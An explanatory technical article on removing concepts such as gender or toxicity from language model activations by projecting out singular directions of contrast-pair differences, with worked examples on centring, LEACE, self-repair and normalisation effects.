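# Removing concepts from language model activations by projecting out singular directions

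## What it means to delete singular directions

Deleting singular directions is a technique for removing a concept from a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes as it processes text. A researcher runs the model on pairs of texts that differ in little besides the concept, such as a sentence with "he" and the same sentence with "she", and records a vector for each text. The researcher then subtracts one vector in each pair from the other and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to find the few directions along which these differences are largest. Finally, the researcher subtracts from the model's activations their components along these directions, which requires no retraining. Researchers have used the technique against gender bias, religious bias and toxic language, and to test whether a model's behaviour depends on a given set of directions.

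### Activations, contrast pairs and the difference matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that stands for a token at a given layer is its activation, written h, with d entries. Each layer adds two terms to the activation it receives. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a study of how to rid models of hidden triggers, gives the step as

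new h = old h + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp,

where the z's are intermediate vectors inside the two components and the W's are the matrices that carry them back into the d-dimensional space. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Since layers add to it and do not overwrite it, a contribution from an early layer stays in the sum unless a later layer happens to cancel it.

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ only in the target concept, which is hard to achieve in practice. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, took natural sentences from five sources, including Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts and television dialogue, and swapped the gendered word in each. They wanted variety because a direction estimated from one template ("This is a ...") may reflect the template as much as gender, and they found that large and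 varied sets of sentences reduced bias more. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe pairs in which both texts contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one for the behaviour of interest and one against it. The researcher has to vary which letter stands for the behaviour, or the differences between the texts will encode the letter too.

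For each pair, the researcher takes one activation per text, usually at the last token or averaged over the tokens that changed, and subtracts one from the other. These differences form the rows of the difference matrix D, which has d columns. Some papers, such as *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026), store the differences as columns instead, which transposes D but doesn't change the method.

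### Decomposing and subtracting

The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as D = U Σ V^T. The columns of V are the singular directions v1, v2, ..., which are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the activation space. The first is the unit vector v that maximizes ‖Dv‖², the sum over all pairs of the squared length of each difference along v. Each later direction maximizes the same quantity among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values, and the square of each is the energy of its direction. U describes how strongly each direction is present in each pair's difference, and the deletion does not use it.

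Suppose three pairs of activations in two dimensions have differences (4,1), (4,−1) and (4,0). The squares add up to 48 along the first axis and 2 along the second, and the cross terms cancel. So v1 is (1,0), with 48 of the 50 units of energy, and v2 is (0,1), with the other 2. Changing the pronoun shifts the activation by 4 along the first axis in every pair. The shift along the second axis varies between pairs and averages to zero.

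The researcher now chooses a rank k, keeps the first k columns of V as a matrix V_k, and replaces each activation by

h' = h − V_k V_k^T h.

V_k^T h is a list of k numbers, the components of h along the chosen directions. Multiplying by V_k turns that list back into a vector in the activation space, which we then subtract from h. The part of h at right angles to the chosen directions doesn't change. If the "he" activation of the first pair is (5,3) and the "she" activation is (1,2), deleting v1 turns them into (0,3) and (0,2). This removes the difference of 4 along the first axis but leaves the difference of 1 along the second.

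In two dimensions, deleting v2 as well would leave nothing. But real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and k is usually small. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compares the technique with a training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It deletes two directions from GPT-2 medium and ten from each of four larger models.

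A direction's energy depends on how the paired texts differ, so a direction can have high energy without representing the concept. Uppaal and colleagues took 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text and listed the vocabulary items most strongly associated with each singular direction of GPT-2. The lists for the first two directions were mostly swear words and insults. The third had words like "disclaimer" and "statement", and the fourth had "nation", "continent" and "empire". The toxic and non-toxic texts evidently differed in topic as well as tone, and the decomposition cannot distinguish between these differences.

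### From word vectors to language models

The method began with word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding derived from Google News text. They took the differences between the words in ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variance in these differences. The drop in variance after that direction was much steeper than for ten random vectors. They subtracted the component along that direction from words that should be gender-neutral, such as the names of occupations, and rescaled the results to unit length. Their algorithm already allowed for a subspace of k directions. They also credit Schmidt with independently proposing to remove several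 gender dimensions, one for each pair.

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction only from words on a list of neutral words, so "mother" kept its gender. Later methods largely dropped this restriction. Deleting a direction inside a language model ordinarily affects every token, including "mother", so it removes legitimate uses of the concept along with stereotyped ones.

Liang and colleagues applied the projection to sentence representations from BERT and ELMo, two models that compute a word's vector from its context. In the same year, Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, applied it to the layers of ELMo and to BERT's subword embeddings, with random vectors for comparison. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applied the extraction step to the hidden states of large language models. It scaled the within-pair differences to a common length before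 finding the top component, so that a few pairs with large differences would not dominate. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, used the operation in the form given here, which stacks the differences as rows, finds the top right-singular vectors, and subtracts the projection onto them.

### Centring, and how it can reverse the result

Most authors call the decomposition step principal component analysis (PCA). PCA normally subtracts the mean of the data before decomposing it, whereas singular value decomposition by itself does not. For differences between contrast pairs, subtracting the mean can change which direction ranks first.

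The same three differences have a mean of (4,0). Subtracting it leaves the rows (0,1), (0,−1) and (0,0). All the remaining energy, 2 units, lies along (0,1), so the top direction has rotated by 90 degrees. Deleting this direction changes the activations (5,3) and (1,2) to (5,0) and (1,0), which are still 4 apart. Centring across pairs has removed the shared effect of the pronoun from the matrix, so the deletion removes the variation between pairs and leaves the shared concept direction intact.

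Im and Li describe the limiting case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The centred differences are then all zero, so their first principal component is undefined, even though the concept would be very easy to find. Real activations come close enough to this case for it to matter. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the model gave the answer matching corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) an average probability of 85.74% when they added the mean difference, compared with 64.32% when they added the first principal component of the differences. The activations for and against the behaviour varied along a line almost perpendicular to that component. Im and Li only added vectors, but deleting a direction that fails to capture the concept will not remove the concept either.

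Centring across pairs is still used. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) stacks and centres the differences across prompts before taking the top k directions. Kresin and colleagues assume that their gender differences have zero mean and compute the covariance directly from D. Differences that all run from female to male do not have zero mean, so unless the mean is subtracted first, their formula uses the uncentred matrix.

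Swapping the two members of a pair reverses the sign of its row, which leaves D^T D and therefore the uncentred singular directions unchanged. Uppaal and colleagues use this property. When they swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on half their pairs, the toxicity of the edited GPT-2 rose only from 26.83% to 28.15%, while that of the model trained with DPO rose from 37.61% to 51.40%. With centring across pairs, the directions removed depend on the arbitrary choice of which text comes first in each pair. Reversing the second difference in the example gives the rows (4,1), (−4,1) and (4,0), and shrinks the mean to (4/3, 2/3). After centring, the top direction lies within four degrees of (1,0), where the concept is.

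"Centring" also has other meanings in this literature. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract each pair's midpoint from its two activations. For example, (5,3) and (1,2) have the midpoint (3, 2.5), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), which are plus and minus half the pair's difference. Midpoint centring therefore gives the same directions as the uncentred D and changes only the scale. Over the three pairs, 24 of the 25 units of energy lie along (1,0), the same share as before. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for modifying activations, offers "Center PCA", which uses midpoints, and "Diff PCA", which applies PCA to the differences. If the PCA routine subtracts the mean in the usual way, the two options return perpendicular directions on the three-pair example.

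The formula that Liang and colleagues print subtracts the mean of each class, male or female, from the sentence vectors in that class. Taken literally, this removes the average difference between the classes before the decomposition, leaving mostly variation in what the sentences are about. Uppaal and colleagues instead compute the average activation of the non-toxic texts, which they associate with punctuation and very common words, and project it out of the difference matrix D so that the later edit doesn't remove it from the model. They report that this average is nearly the same as the first singular vector of the unprocessed matrix, so without centring, the method would have removed the direction for common words first and toxicity second. Without this step, the edited GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) of 94.89, compared with 32.50 with the step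 and 29.70 for the unedited model.

Neither version of D is safe by default. The uncentred matrix keeps everything the pairs share, including the concept direction, and centring across pairs removes all of it.

### Where the deletion takes place

The simplest option is to subtract the component at one layer and let the remaining layers run on the result. Those layers can still write along the deleted directions, for instance by copying the concept from token positions that the edit did not touch. Deleting the directions at every layer and position prevents this. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) deletes them this way, with a separate basis for each layer, because a concept's direction changes across layers and a basis from one layer may miss it a few layers later. The study also removes a set of directions from a steering vector before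 adding the vector to the model, to test whether the vector's effect depends on them.

A narrower target is the output of a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Jahan ranks the heads by how sensitive they are to a change of pronoun and deletes four directions from the output of each selected head. (In that paper, k is the number of heads and r is what is called the rank elsewhere.) The edit is milder than switching off the whole head because it leaves the rest of the head's output intact.

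The researcher can also write the deletion into the weights by replacing a matrix W with (I − V_k V_k^T) W. The edited matrix then contributes nothing along the deleted directions, whatever its input, and the model needs no extra computation when it runs. Uppaal and colleagues edit only the second weight matrix of the MLPs, from the middle layers upward. This removes the deleted directions only from the MLP term of the residual sum. The attention term and the contributions of earlier layers can still carry a component along v1, which subtracting from the activation h would have removed.

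### Adding a vector, or restoring the average

A better-known way to edit activations is to add a steering vector, h' = h + v, with the same v for every input. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the usual ways of building one from differences between paired activations, which are also the raw data for D. Activation Addition uses the difference from a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs. Adding (−4,0) to (5,3) and (1,2) gives (1,3) and (−3,2), which are as far apart as before, so the layer still distinguishes "he" from "she". The steering vector pushes the model toward one side of the distinction, whereas deletion sets both first coordinates to zero and so removes the distinction along that direction. Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best single shift, in that it brings the negative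 activations closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. A deletion may need several directions, since the differences seldom lie on one line.

The other close relative replaces the component with its average. With μ as the mean activation over ordinary text, the edit is

h' = h − V_k V_k^T (h − μ).

Deletion sets the activation's component along the chosen singular directions to zero, while mean replacement sets it to its mean. After either edit, the component is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. If the mean is near zero, the two edits give nearly the same result.

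The average component along a direction is sometimes very far from zero. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often almost independent of the input. In the middle layers, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B its share was 97%, which fell to 3% when they left out the first token position. Such a component is close to constant at the first position. Replacing it with the average for that position would change little, but setting it to zero would give the later layers an input unlike any in training. Earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite traced massive activations to individual weights whose removal can severely degrade a model. Subtraction within contrast pairs cancels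 such a constant where both texts share it, but does not force the singular directions to be perpendicular to the massive component, and even a small overlap with it is enough to cause damage when those directions are deleted.

### Three things a deletion may change

The first is what a probe can detect. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise the concept from activations. Liang and colleagues write that a vector orthogonal to the estimated subspace "therefore contains no bias", which follows only if bias means the component inside that subspace. In the example, the first pair still differs by 1 after v1 is projected out. Whether a probe can use what remains depends on the whole distribution of activations, and plain projection gives weaker guarantees here than methods that account for the covariance of the data.

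Deleting directions can affect a probe and the model's output differently. A probe may detect a concept at a layer even though the concept has no effect on later layers, so a deletion can make the probe fail without changing the model's text. The output can also change while the concept stays detectable, if the later layers depended on the deleted directions and the probe did not.

Deleting a direction can also damage abilities unrelated to the concept. Grammar, topic and word frequency are represented in the same space, so a direction that encodes gender or toxicity may also encode some of them. Researchers therefore measure this damage separately. Kresin and colleagues record how far the word vectors move and how many of their nearest neighbours they keep, and Jahan tracks the loss on ordinary text alongside the bias score. The unprotected edit that Uppaal and colleagues made to GPT-2 shows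 why a toxicity score alone is not enough. It reduced toxicity to 9.91%, compared with 26.83% for their recommended version, but the edited model continued prompts with invented Latin names and fragments of code.

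## What the mathematics says about deleting one more direction

Each deletion removes something from the activations, so the energy left in the differences never rises as k grows. Neither does the best accuracy that a newly fitted linear predictor can reach. But the concept's effect on the model's output can shrink and then grow again, because the later layers keep the weights they had before the edit.

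### What cannot rise as k grows

Let h_k be the activation h without its components along the first k singular directions. Since the directions are mutually perpendicular, deleting the next one gives

h_{k+1} = h_k − v_{k+1} v_{k+1}^T h_k.

h_{k+1} is a linear function of h_k, so anyone who has h_k can compute h_{k+1}. They can't recover h_k from h_{k+1} alone, because the projection removes the component along v_{k+1}.

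After k deletions, the remaining energy is the sum of the squared singular values from the (k+1)th onward, so the next deletion lowers it by exactly the square of the (k+1)th. Projecting out a direction cannot make a vector longer, so the two activations in any pair move closer together or stay the same distance apart.

Any linear predictor on h_{k+1} with weights w and constant b outputs b + w^T h_{k+1}. This equals b + u^T h_k, where u is w with its component along v_{k+1} removed. Every linear predictor available after k+1 deletions was therefore already available after k, so deleting another direction cannot improve the best one. The same argument applies to small neural networks whose first layer is a linear map with unconstrained weights.

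The argument applies to the full population of texts. On a finite sample, deleting a direction can raise measured accuracy, because a predictor with fewer directions to use overfits less. This probably happened in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), where removing one direction with a nonlinear version of the paper's deletion method raised a profession classifier's accuracy from 0.61 to 0.68. The paper reports significant overfitting in that setting.

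The predictor's weights must also be freely refitted after each deletion. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove a related result in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. If two projections delete the same subspace but treat the rest of the space differently, linear predictors refitted after each make identical predictions. This result fails if training penalises large weights, because one projection may require larger weights than the other to produce the same predictions.

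### When a linear predictor can do no better than a constant

*LEACE* (2023), named after its method of least-squares concept erasure, gives the exact condition under which a linear predictor has nothing left to use. It proves that the following are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any convex loss function.
- The mean activation is the same in every class.
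- Every component of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

If all classes have the same mean, a linear predictor can do no better than the best constant prediction under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average prediction, which for a linear predictor is its prediction at the class mean. When the means are equal, a constant that always outputs this prediction therefore does at least as well as the predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small weight along the difference improves on the best constant under the logistic loss.

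The theorem covers the convex losses normally used to train probes, but it does not cover accuracy, which is not convex. Suppose that along some direction one class always has the value 0, while the other has the value −1 in 90% of its texts and 9 in the remaining 10%. Both classes have mean 0, so logistic regression does best with a weight of zero. But if the classes are equally common, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of the texts correctly. The nesting argument also limits this threshold's accuracy, but zero covariance does not reduce that accuracy to chance.

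For a concept with two classes, the covariance between activation and label is a multiple of the difference between the class means, δ. Deleting δ alone therefore satisfies the theorem. A concept with c classes needs at most c−1 directions. *LEACE* lowered the rank of BERT's embeddings by 17 when it removed 18 part-of-speech labels. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method, repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction of its weights. After INLP had removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, a classifier still did better than the majority rate.

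INLP needs so many rounds partly because a probe's weights generally do not point along δ. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes the pattern, which is the direction along which the activation covaries with the concept, from the filter, which is the direction that best predicts the concept. In an example from the appendix of *LEACE*, x1 and the label z are independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x2 = x1 + z. Only x2 covaries with z, so the pattern is (0,1). But a probe can recover z exactly as x2 − x1, so the filter is (−1,1). Projecting out the filter leaves both coordinates equal to x1 + z/2, which still covaries with z, whereas projecting out the pattern leaves only x1, which is independent of z.

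LEACE uses both directions. For two classes its edit is

h' = h − δ g^T (h − μ), with g = Σ^{-1}δ / (δ^T Σ^{-1} δ),

where μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit measures the concept with the filter g and subtracts along the pattern δ. Of all the affine edits (a linear map plus a constant) that bring the covariance to zero, this one moves the activations least on average. In the example it replaces x2 by x1, at a mean squared distance of 1, whereas plain projection replaces x2 by 0, at a distance of 2. LEACE keeps the part of x2 that x1 can predict, which has nothing to do with the label. The two edits coincide if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves for the deletion of a steering vector. Real activations are far from that.

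A classifier trained on activations can still be biased after a concept has been hidden from linear predictors. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies and measured how often a profession classifier correctly identified the women and the men in each profession. The typical gap between the two rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited embeddings raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because equal means for women and men overall do not imply equal means among nurses or among surgeons.

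### Why the top singular directions lack this guarantee

The singular directions of the difference matrix D depend on more than the mean difference. For n contrast pairs with mean difference δ,

D^T D / n = δδ^T + C,

where C is the covariance of the differences across pairs. So v1 is the unit vector that maximizes (δ·v)² + v^T C v. A direction along which the differences are large but vary in sign can rank above one along which they are small but consistent, although only the second contributes much to the mean.

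After k deletions, the remaining mean difference is δ − V_k V_k^T δ, which is zero only if δ lies in the span of v1 to vk. Otherwise, the activations still covary with the label, and a linear predictor with enough data can use that covariance. The span is certain to contain δ once k reaches the rank of D, because it then contains every row of D and therefore their average. At that point, the two activations in every pair are identical. With several hundred varied pairs, however, the rank may also be several hundred.

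Even then, the guarantee covers only the sampled pairs. In ordinary text, passages about women and passages about men differ in subject matter as well as pronouns, so the difference between their mean activations can point in a different direction. After a researcher deletes the whole mean difference for a set of pronoun swaps, a linear predictor may still be able to tell biographies of women from biographies of men.

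Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by using labels. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), takes the singular value decomposition of the matrix of covariances between activations and labels and deletes the directions with the largest singular values. Directions that vary a lot but don't covary with the label get a singular value of zero, however much energy they would have in D. The rank of the matrix limits how many directions there are to delete, and *LEACE* shows that SAL meets the zero-covariance condition once it has deleted all of them. For two classes there is only one, the direction of δ.

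One of their results appears to contradict this, since one direction should be enough for a two-class concept. On the GloVe word embeddings, a linear classifier could identify male-associated and female-associated words perfectly. Deleting one direction did not change its accuracy, and deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. This is probably because the derivation assumes that the activations and labels have mean zero, and the computation did not centre them. If it used raw embeddings and a label with one column per class, the matrix would have rank two, with the two class means as its columns (up to scale). Its first singular direction would then lie close to what the two means share, and the second close to their difference. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after 30 deletions, which is consistent with the theorem because it covers only linear predictors.

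### How the gap in the output can grow again

All these results concern predictors fitted after the edit. In a language model, however, the layers after the deletion keep their old weights. Holsteg and colleagues note that their equivalence does not hold in this case, and that retraining the last layer of a language model is seldom feasible. Shao and colleagues found that the original classifier often stopped working on projected inputs, so they retrained it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) includes this difficulty in its evaluation by training gender and profession probes on the original activations and then freezing them.

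Suppose the later layers act as one fixed set of read-out weights w, which turns the activation into an output such as the score for "he" minus the score for "she". The output gap is the average difference in this score between the two members of a pair. With components taken along the singular directions, the gap after k deletions is

w_{k+1} δ_{k+1} + w_{k+2} δ_{k+2} + ...

In an example with three singular directions, v1 to v3, the mean difference along them is (5, 3, 2) and the read-out weights are (0.2, −0.5, 1.25). The directions contribute 1.0, −1.5 and 2.5 to the gap, for a total of 2.0. The mean squared differences along them are 100, 30 and 10. These are the squared singular values divided by the number of pairs, so v1 has the largest singular value and comes first.

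| k | Mean difference left | Mean squared difference left | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 3, 2) | 140 | 2.0 |
| 1 | (0, 3, 2) | 40 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The first deletion halves the gap. The second makes it wider than in the unedited model, because v2 had been cancelling part of the contribution from v3. The two deletions together remove 93% of the energy, so a rule that stops at 90% would choose k = 2, the worst value in the table. The fixed read-out responds more strongly at k = 2 than at k = 1, but a newly fitted linear predictor could do no better.

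These numbers must be consistent with the definition of singular directions. Along each direction the squared mean cannot exceed the mean square, and 25, 9 and 4 are below 100, 30 and 10. The numbers must also satisfy a joint condition, because the average product of the components along two different singular directions is zero. The weighted sum of a pair's three components, with weights 5/100, 3/30 and 2/10, has mean 25/100 + 9/30 + 4/10 = 0.95. Because the cross terms vanish, its mean square is also 0.95. Its squared mean is about 0.90, which is below 0.95, so pairs with these properties can exist. In general, the three fractions, each a squared mean divided by the corresponding mean square, must sum to at most 1.

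The gap does have an upper bound that falls as more directions are deleted. The gap is the inner product of the remaining weights and the remaining mean difference, so it cannot exceed the product of their lengths. In the example, this product falls from 8.4 to 4.9, 2.5 and then 0. The gap starts far below the bound because the contributions partly cancel, and it reaches the bound at k = 2, when only one contribution is left.

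Deleting one more direction widens the gap in two cases. In the first, the direction's contribution has the opposite sign to the current gap, so removing it eliminates an offset to the other contributions, as in the table. In the second, the contribution has the same sign as the gap but is more than twice its size, so removing it reverses the gap's sign and makes the gap larger. A direction's energy does not indicate its sign in the read-out, so a plot of the singular values cannot predict either case.

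### Later layers compensate

The example treats everything after the deletion as one fixed set of weights. In a real model, deleting a signal also changes what the later components add. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another partly compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's top prediction.

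Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on general text. They measured how much each head contributed directly to the score of the correct next word, and how much that score changed when they replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. For many heads in later layers, the score changed less than the direct contribution implied. This self-repair varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

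In one mechanism they describe, a later component partly erases what an earlier one wrote. Let an early component P add x to a score, and let a later component N, which responds to P, add −0.7x. The total is 0.3x. Deleting P's output also removes N's response, so the score falls by only 0.3x although P contributed x. If the deleted directions instead contain N's output but not P's, the score rises from 0.3x to x. This second case follows from the same arithmetic and corresponds to deleting v2 and keeping v3.

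Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like N. In Llama-7B, the most active of these made up for at least 10% of one head's direct contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. Which neurons did this varied with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that made up for the most on more than 16% of the words.

Deleting a signal doesn't show whether such components switch on after the loss or were already opposing the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, distinguished these cases by changing a signal in steps. They asked four models to judge pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations from their value on one statement toward their value on its opposite, and measured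 the contributions of later components at each step. A backup that switches on would show no response until the signal fell below some level. Instead, the contributions changed approximately linearly with the signal. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between reasonably well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

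So opposing contributions like those of v2 and v3 do exist in unedited models. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single word, and from components that Ahmad and colleagues chose because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. They also intervened on individual neurons. Deleting the singular directions of contrast pairs plausibly triggers the same response, but this is an inference from their results.

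### Normalisation enlarges what remains

Before most of its computations, a language model rescales the activation to a standard length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the deletion removes a component of length 6. The remainder has length 8, since 10² − 6² = 8². Rescaling then makes the remaining components 1.25 times as large as they would have been without the deletion. If the deleted direction contributed nothing to the output gap, the gap grows by 25%.

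When the deletion removes a share s of the squared length, normalization enlarges the rest by a factor of 1/√(1−s). Removing 1% enlarges the rest by only 0.5%, while removing 75% doubles it. Deleting another direction raises the factor or leaves it unchanged. The formula is exact for RMSNorm, a common method that divides by the length, when it acts directly on the edited activation. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the activation's entries, which changes the factor slightly.

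Rushing and Nanda derived the effect on a model's final scores and also measured it. If S is the normalisation factor before the edit and S' the factor after it, the change in a score is

(S/S' − 1) × old score + (S/S') × change in the direct contribution.

Suppose the old score is 10 and the edit removes a contribution of 1. The remaining 9 is multiplied by S/S', the ratio of the normalisation scale before the edit to the scale after it. If S/S' is 1.02, the score falls by 0.82 instead of 1. If S/S' is 1.25, the score rises by 1.25, even though the edit removed something that supported it. Researchers observed such increases when they set the output of a head in the last attention layer to zero. No attention or MLP layer came after that head, so only the normalisation could have caused the increase. For another head, they looked at the words where its contribution was largest. The ratio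 exceeded 1 for 100% of these words when they set the head's output to zero, 99% when they replaced it with its average, and 91% when they replaced it with the head's output on an unrelated text.

They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but advise treating this figure as rough. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to normalisation. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron from one natural value toward another, which need not shorten the activation. Projecting out a direction never lengthens the activation and usually shortens it. When the deleted singular directions account for much of the activation's length, the effect of normalisation may therefore be closer to the 30% estimate.

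Normalisation does not explain why later components compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) disabled a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small and tried to identify the heads that back them up. Its method separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect, when normalisation ran as usual. The score rose to 0.983 when the study held the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model, so the backup effect remained and was easier to detect.

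### Deletion also removes part of the average activation

Plain projection sets the value along each deleted direction to zero, which may not be neutral. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, the "he" text had the value 5 along the first axis and the "she" text had 1, so the neutral value is their midpoint, 3. Deleting the direction sets both to 0, so later layers receive a value typical of text that is even more strongly female than the "she" example.

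Ahmad and colleagues measure this on a scale where a text's own value is 1, its partner's value is −1 and the midpoint between them is 0. Deletion puts the "he" text at −1.5. Using the average over many texts instead would put the result near 0 on average, but pairs whose midpoint lies far from the overall mean, or whose two values are close together, can still end up well away from 0.

With a fixed linear read-out, the shift is the same for both members of a pair and cancels out of the output gap, but it matters for tests that measure the output for a single text. Suppose the read-out weight on the first axis is 0.5 and a sentence about a doctor, with no pronoun, has the value 3. The axis contributes 1.5 toward "he" before the deletion and 0 after it. If the other directions together favor "she", the output now does too. The shift can also change the gap when later layers are nonlinear,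 because it may move neurons across the point where they start to respond. These effects follow from the form of the edit, but their size depends on the model.

The mean replacement described earlier avoids the shift because it applies the projection only to the deviation from the average, h − μ. Unlike centring the rows of D, it does not change which directions are chosen. The LEACE formula contains the same term, and *LEACE* proves that preserving the mean gives the smallest possible edit.

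*LEACE* also compared its method with a version of SAL that has no such term. It removed part-of-speech information at every layer of several models and measured how well they then predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. LLaMA-7B scored 0.69 both without an edit and with random subspaces of the same size deleted. It scored 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only word frequencies. The two methods differ in how they treat correlations between directions as well as the mean, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the damage came from shifting the mean.

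An edit at one layer changes the mean activation at later layers. If a researcher computes all the means and directions from the unedited model and applies every deletion at once, those for later layers no longer match the activations being edited. *LEACE* therefore works through the layers in order and computes each edit from activations produced with the earlier edits in place.

Affine edits can lengthen an activation, which plain projection cannot do. LEACE can have this effect because it subtracts along one direction an amount measured along another. In some models, activations at particular layers grew so much that the computation broke down. *LEACE* addresses this by blending the edit with an orthogonal projection until the total variance no longer exceeds its original value. Any such blend still brings the covariance with the label to zero.

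Other affine edits move one class onto another instead of deleting a subspace. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives the best edits for matching either the target class's mean or both its mean and covariance. It proves that matching both removes, on average, the tendency of activations to cluster by an attribute such as gender. In its experiments, the edits reduced gender and dialect bias in classifiers and toxicity in generated text.

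### Scores that ignore the sign

Some apparent rebounds occur because the score ignores the sign of the output gap. With the same mean difference of (5, 3, 2) but read-out weights of (0.3, 0.5, −0.5), the contributions to the gap are 1.5, 1.5 and −1.0. The gap is 2.0 before any deletion, 0.5 after one, −1.0 after two and 0 after three. A score that records only the gap's size falls from 2.0 to 0.5, then rises to 1.0. At k = 2 the model leans toward the other group, but the score makes it look as if the original bias has started to return.

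The opposite mistake is also possible. With weights of (0.6, −0.5, 0.25), the signed gap goes from 2.0 to −1.0, then 0.5, then 0 as each direction is deleted. Its size falls at every step, so an unsigned score would improve steadily and hide the reversal after the first deletion.

The fairness measure that *LEACE* and Shao et al. both use for professions has this property. It squares the gap between women and men in each profession, averages the squares and takes the root. If an edit changed the gap for nurses from 0.1 in favour of women to 0.1 in favour of men, the measure would stay the same.

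## What tests on the vectors find: association scores and probes

The tests of a deletion that take the least compute use only the vectors. A researcher computes a score before and after the deletion, without running the rest of the model. Association scores measure how strongly words such as "engineer" lean toward male or female words, and probes measure how well a classifier can still predict the concept from the vectors. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same deletion.

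### Direct bias and WEAT

Kresin and colleagues tested the deletion on GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText word embeddings. They scaled every word vector to unit length and computed the principal components of the differences between the words in gendered pairs. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten over 93%. They then deleted the first k components together for increasing k. In a separate experiment, they deleted each component alone.

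The shares of variance are weaker evidence for a small gender subspace than they look. The differences between n pairs have at most n components, and the paper doesn't give n. If 20 pairs had equally long, mutually perpendicular differences, ten components would hold half the variance even though the pairs had nothing in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their shares with those of random vectors, but Kresin and colleagues report no such comparison.

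Their first score is direct bias. For a word w with vector v(w), and a unit vector g that represents the gender direction, it is

DB(w) = |v(w) · g|.

They average this over words that should be neutral.

The second score comes from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It compares two sets of target words X and Y, such as mathematics and art terms, with two sets of attribute words A and B, such as male and female names. The association of a word w is

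s(w, A, B) = (average cosine between w and the words in A) − (average cosine between w and the words in B).

The WEAT score is the association of the words in X minus that of the words in Y. For example, it is positive if mathematics terms (X) lie closer to male names than art terms (Y) do.

In all three embeddings, direct bias dropped almost to zero at k = 1 and stayed there. WEAT fell more slowly and rose again at some values of k, and its pattern differed between embeddings. Deleting any single component changed WEAT little. Kresin and colleagues conclude that direct bias lies in the first component and that associative bias is spread over many dimensions. They plot both scores on a normalised scale and give no table of values, so we cannot tell how much WEAT rose.

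### Direct bias can be zero by algebra

The paper doesn't say how it computes g. If g is the first component u1, then after the deletion every word has

v' · u1 = v · u1 − (v · u1)(u1 · u1) = 0,

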